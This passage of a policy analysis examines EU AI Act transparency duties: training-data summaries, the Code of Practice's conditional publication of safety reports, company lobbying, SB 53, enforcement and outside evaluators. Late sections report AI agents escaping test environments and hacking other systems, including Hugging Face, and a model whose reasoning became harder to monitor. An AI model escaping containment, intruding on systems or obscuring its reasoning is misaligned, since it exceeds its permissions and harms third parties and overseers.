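| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped data | Names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers; collection period; kinds of website; a list of the largest domains |
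| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of any models on the market that generated it; information about other models used |

Another field covers any other sources, such as digitised paper archives. The European Commission requires little disclosure about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. That is reasonable for them, but it doesn't help an author whose publisher signed the deal, or a researcher studying which newspapers a model was trained on.

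A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that type of content. A provider that took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name every dataset above 300 billion tokens. At most 33 text datasets can pass that threshold, however many a provider uses.

For scraped data, the provider ranks domains by the amount of content taken from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large provider that scraped 2 million domains would list 200,000 of them, while a small firm with the same crawl would list 1,000. The 1,000 cap applies above 20,000 domains, which is a small crawl for a language model.

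Because the ranking goes by volume, a photographer's personal website with forty pictures will almost certainly be in the unlisted 90%. For those domains, the Commission only recommends that providers answer rightsholders' questions voluntarily. The rule also has a large gap because it covers only what the provider scraped or had scraped on its behalf. Pages taken from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, count as a public dataset, so the provider names the archive but does not have to list any domains from it.

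The last part of the summary covers how the provider handles copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content. Providers must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market, and update it every six months if they train the model further, or sooner after a significant change. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027, and the provider may leave gaps if it explains why it could not recover the information. The AI Office can check whether a summary is complete and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It will not investigate whether a provider used a particular work.

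### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release in the EU. OpenAI follows the template's structure and ticks the highest range for text, images, audio and video. Some of the information is useful to website owners, who learn that the crawler is called GPTBot and that they can block it through robots.txt, the file in which sites set rules for crawlers. ChatGPT users learn that OpenAI may have trained the model on their conversations unless they opted out. OpenAI also names its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data.

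In the field for the largest scraped domains, however, OpenAI lists only kinds of site, including research and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". The template requires a list of the top 10% of domain names, gives "example.com" as the format, and suggests a downloadable file. A description of categories doesn't seem to meet that requirement, though OpenAI has a possible defence because the Commission's notice in places describes this field as "in a summarised narrative form".

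Other answers are similarly hard to use:

- Common Crawl is the only dataset that OpenAI names, and it does not specify which of the archive's dated snapshots it used. With the dates, a publisher could look up its own pages.
- The template offers "yes" and "no" for whether the provider has licensed data from rightsholders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked that, explaining that its partnerships "may include" access to archives.
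- OpenAI gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data, more than two years before the company was founded, without explaining where the early material came from.
- It reports "strong English coverage" but no share for any language, so a researcher could not judge how well the data represents, say, Latvian.

A newspaper publisher therefore cannot find out from the summary whether OpenAI trained the model on its articles. The summary does not mention newspapers or books, even as categories. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that this matters because a rightsholder making a copyright claim has to prove that the provider used the work.

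A pending case shows what can happen without such proof. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the CJEU. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges in November that the questions on training were hypothetical and inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The questions he considered admissible concern articles that the chatbot retrieves to answer users, which the template lets providers leave out of the summary. The opinion does not bind the court. The case began before the duty to publish a summary applied, so a summary could not have helped Like Company in time. But a later claimant with only a list of website categories would have the same difficulty showing that its articles were used for training.

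### How many providers comply

For most of the first year, the largest companies published no training-data summary. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty to publish one took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only brief passages about training data in the two companies' documentation, and not much more in Mistral's.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched systematically for public training-data summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on 242 criteria, such as whether each field was complete and whether a reader could act on the answer. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus did best,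 with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33% and 25%. The researchers chose the criteria and weights, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact percentages.

The threat of fines seems to have had more effect than the duty alone. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab, the research group behind the January study, counted 39 summaries and 20 models without one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The group had trouble finding many of the summaries and reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. It also found that xAI's summary for Grok mentioned no measures to remove child sexual abuse material, although the template has a field for illegal content.

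The AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one. The count of missing summaries may be too high, because the Commission lets one summary cover several models if the content is identical. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI all get C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness, while most of the top grades go to small open-source projects. These projects have less to lose from disclosure, but Nvidia, a large commercial company, gets a B for transparency, which suggests that the other companies could reveal more than they do.

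### Is a list of sources a trade secret?

Margoni and King argue that training data is rarely a trade secret. Collections such as Common Crawl consist of public material that anyone in the field can obtain, and they are too diffuse to count as a definable secret. The method of selection may qualify, such as the rules that determine which pages a crawler collects. The template doesn't require providers to reveal that method, and a competitor could not reliably work it out from the resulting list, because many different filters could produce a similar one. The argument is weaker for specialised private collections, such as annotated medical images, which Margoni and King accept can be trade secrets.

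Companies reply that disclosure would weaken their competitive position. When Google agreed to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, it warned that requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. The legal definition of a trade secret partly supports this argument, because a combination of public items can be secret if the combination itself is not generally known. Choosing good sources is expensive, and a rival could save much of that cost by copying the list. The concern is even stronger for synthetic data. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, says developers increasingly keep this data secret because it has become important to their competitiveness.

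However, the trade-secret objection is weak for scraped domains. The template doesn't require providers to disclose how much they took from each site or how they filtered it afterwards, and a rival would need both to reproduce the dataset. Website owners can already see in their server logs when GPTBot visits, although they can't tell whether OpenAI used what it collected. The Commission also weighed trade secrets when it chose the template's fields, so a provider that leaves out a field is in effect reopening a decision that the Act gave to the AI Office.

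Providers may also withhold their sources to avoid legal claims, a reason that trade-secret law does not protect. The Law Society of Ireland warns that publishing sources could expose providers to such claims. The AI Accountability Lab noticed that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries it read. That may be a coincidence, since the summaries name few sources of any kind, but a provider facing such a lawsuit has an incentive to stay vague.

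Margoni and King also argue that the template itself gives rightsholders more information than before but probably not enough to enforce all their rights, because it accepts narrative descriptions and leaves so much to providers' judgement. They propose a fuller public summary, with annotated domain lists and figures on compliance with opt-outs. Under this proposal and their plan for authorities to check secrecy claims, OpenAI could withhold its list of domains only after persuading the AI Office that the list was a trade secret.

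## The Code of Practice: are safety reports published?

Companies record test results, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network and how well their safeguards work, in safety documents. The Code of Practice sets out who receives them. These documents are separate from the training-data summary, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra contains no test results.

Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. The chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

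### What signatories write, and for whom

The Model Documentation Form collects the information in Annexes XI and XII in one place. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, March 2025) includes a version that marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model, with no column for the public. Some items are precise, such as the number of parameters to two significant figures. Those companies receive their part without asking. The AI Office must request its part and state a legal basis and purpose, and national authorities must go through the AI Office.

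The final version is in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Signatories must publish contact details for requests and normally answer customers' further questions within 14 days. The Code only encourages them to consider publishing the documentation itself. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a response from a human rights group, welcomes "publicly accessible documentation" of model architecture, but the Transparency Chapter doesn't require signatories to make it public.

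The other two documents come from the Safety and Security chapter. A safety framework is the company's general plan. It explains which risks the company looks for, at what level of capability it takes extra precautions, and who is responsible. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

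A Model Report applies the framework to one model. It describes the model's capabilities, the safeguards, and the tests and their results. It also explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report includes random samples of the model's answers in those tests, which let the AI Office check whether a summary score is fair.

| Document | AI Office | Business customers | Public |
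|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | On request | The items meant for them | Only if the company chooses |
| Safety framework | Full text | No right to it | Summary, under a condition |
| Model Report | Full text, normally by the model's release | No right to it | Summary, under a condition |

### How publication became conditional

Under the November 2024 draft, companies were expected to publish their Model Reports. Providers objected that this was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, according to the drafters' notes in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released that December. The second draft kept publication as a minimum commitment but made it easier to meet. Companies could instead publish a system card, a safety document that many already released with new models. They could redact details if disclosing them would substantially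 increase systemic risk, and commercial information if the harm from disclosing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under a proposed performance indicator, they would have five days after a model's EU release to publish.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such indicators in March. It also added a condition that signatories would publish information about systemic risks only where this was necessary to assess and reduce them.

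On 3 July 2025 the Commission told participants that the public-transparency provisions had no legal basis in the Act and would be removed. The final text, published a week later, kept a weaker version. Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Measure 10.2). A Model Report summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. Companies may remove details to keep safeguards effective and to protect sensitive commercial information, and they no longer have to weigh commercial harm against the benefit to society. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed the final Code's protection of trade secrets (BSA,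 2025).

A company does not have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Among other things, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not know of any difference that would increase the risk. If all of a company's models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its framework either. The exemption is reasonable for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely cover a company's most capable new release, which normally scores higher than the previous one.

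The necessity condition is a bigger problem because the Code doesn't define it. A safety researcher could argue that publication is nearly always necessary, since outsiders find mistakes that a company and its regulator miss. A company could reply that it is almost never necessary, since the AI Office already has the full report. The company is the first to decide whether publication is necessary. The AI Office can disagree, but outsiders have to argue for publication without knowing what the report contains.

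### The companies' objections

Some of the companies' arguments are public because Germany's lobby register publishes papers that lobbyists send to ministries. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent two of these papers to the economy ministry, on 10 February and 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

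In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected that the documentation duties went beyond the Act and could expose trade secrets. It also warned of "information hazards", meaning information that could help someone cause harm, and of figures that readers might misinterpret because the industry has no standard way to measure them. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it asked for amounts of training data to be reported in ranges and for outside assessment to be optional.

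A third paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is marked confidential and presents the views of several unnamed providers. Google's German subsidiary sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). One sentence matches Microsoft's February paper almost word for word, so Microsoft may well have been one of the providers.

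Most of these objections concern documentation for regulators and customers, not publication. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold information from the AI Office, because Article 78 requires the Office to keep it confidential. The joint paper still proposed replacing the description of all tests and results with "a general statement explaining any testing carried out on the model", which could have hidden a bad result even from the AI Office.

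In the joint paper, the companies said that the commitment on publication partly exceeded the Act's scope and raised confidentiality and security problems. They wanted to remove anything without a tangible safety benefit. They also wanted to stop outside evaluators from publishing results, because publication could discourage companies from cooperating with evaluators.

Their strongest argument is about scope. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, but not to publish their assessments. The legislators required providers to publish a training-data summary, so they could have required publication here too.

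The security argument depends on the level of detail. A prompt that defeats a safeguard can help an attacker much more than the finding that a model has reached a certain level of hacking skill. Google has used the argument fairly broadly. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores companies on openness, Google declined to name its five largest public datasets. It said that detailed reporting could help attackers poison the data by planting harmful material where a model will learn from it. That risk exists, but OpenAI has since named Common Crawl in its own summary.

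The risk that readers will misread a result is a better reason to explain it than to keep it secret. That risk does justify caution when comparing companies' scores, since two companies may test the same ability in different ways.

### The case for publication, and California's law

The day after the Commission's announcement of 3 July, the European Writers' Council and five other organisations, including SaferAI and The Future Society, responded with an open letter, reproduced in the writers' council's *Code of Practice* (2025). Four individuals, some of them legal scholars, also signed it. The signatories argued that AI companies expose people to severe risks without their consent, and that people who know about a risk can point out flaws in the company's assessment and prepare defences. Since companies have to write the reports anyway, publishing them would add little cost. At a minimum,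 the signatories wanted anyone to be able to obtain a report on request.

The cost argument covers only the work of producing a report. Companies worry more about losing control of the information. Access on request would do little to ease that worry because, as the signatories acknowledged, recipients could share what they learned.

They relied on Article 95 of the Act, but that article concerns voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems, which are a different instrument from the Code of Practice. They also cited the right to information in Article 169 of the EU's founding treaty, which commits the Union to promote that right for consumers but does not itself oblige companies to publish anything. Article 56 of the Act gives them a better argument because it provides for codes that cover proportionate measures to manage systemic risks. If outside scrutiny makes a model safer, publication can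 be one of those measures.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a practical test of the secrecy claim. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their catastrophic-risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. This duty applies whether or not anyone judges publication necessary. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

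This seriously weakens any claim that a whole framework is a trade secret, because what a company has published in California is no longer secret in the EU. Companies evidently read each other's frameworks, since Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to OpenAI's and to the one Anthropic wrote for SB 53.

The comparison is less useful for full Model Reports, since California also requires only summaries and lets companies protect trade secrets. SB 53 is also limited to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, which excludes much of the harmful manipulation that the EU Code covers. The EU could most easily borrow the duty to explain redactions, so that readers would know what kind of information was missing.

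### Who signed, and what they have published

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports that Google and xAI had strong reservations. xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, so it committed to the Model Report but must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements.

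Before the Code, companies published safety reports when they chose. In spring 2025 Google released a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model available as a preview, and an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune called the card "meager". Signatories now publish substantial safety documents, but many had done so before the Code existed, so it's hard to know how much the Code has changed what they publish.

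OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how informative these documents can be. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that OpenAI reported in the card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment. In tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI also counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done what it declined to do. That is a cautious choice, but it means the score is not a simple measure of ability.

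Martino Lena criticises the Code for letting companies decide which of these judgements to disclose, so one provider can satisfy it by disclosing very little while another discloses a great deal. The proposed solution is for the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise, and for companies to explain their choice at each point. This would make reports easier to compare, but the public would benefit only if companies published their explanations.

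### What the public learns from enforcement

In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

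Benifei's complaint was about what the authorities knew. Under the Code, signatories promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models to the AI Office within five days of learning of them. The blog post informed everyone, but a prompt report could have addressed the complaint without telling the public anything, because these reports are confidential.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, using outside experts if it wishes. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply, reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market, and Article 101 lets it impose fines, including for misleading answers. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers.

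The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December, that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish its questions or the answers, and Article 78 protects confidential material in those answers. The Omnibus duty to publish decisions covers AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, not requests to model providers.

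On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, and the investigations could settle that question. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would have much less power over incidents that happen before a model goes on sale, and the public would depend even more on voluntary disclosure.

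### Outside evaluators who may publish

In 2026 two of the largest providers agreed to let outside evaluators publish findings, which the joint paper of February 2025 had opposed. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

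OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Having four evaluators makes OpenAI less dependent on one group's judgement, but Anthropic's terms appear to give Anthropic less control over the published text than OpenAI has. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if customers build products on the model before a finding appears.

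These agreements weaken the claim that publication would stop companies from cooperating. But the agreements are voluntary, and companies can quickly change their policies on access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access, a few days before its chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. Officials in such teams would have a legal mandate that METR lacks, but Article 78 would restrict what they could tell the public.

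*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of Cambridge, proposes a technical way to publish a result without exposing the model. The company sends its encrypted model to a sealed area of a computer chip, and the auditor sends the test questions and the program that marks the answers, also encrypted. Neither can see the other's material. The chip runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a digital signature that links the score to that exact model and test. Anyone can check the signature in a public log, and users can verify that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

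The method would protect trade secrets and prevent a company from submitting one model for testing and selling another, but it is still far from practical for the largest models. The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce the extra cost considerably, but users would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Users also can't tell from a signed score whether the auditor chose a good test, or whether the company, having seen the result, was right to release the model.
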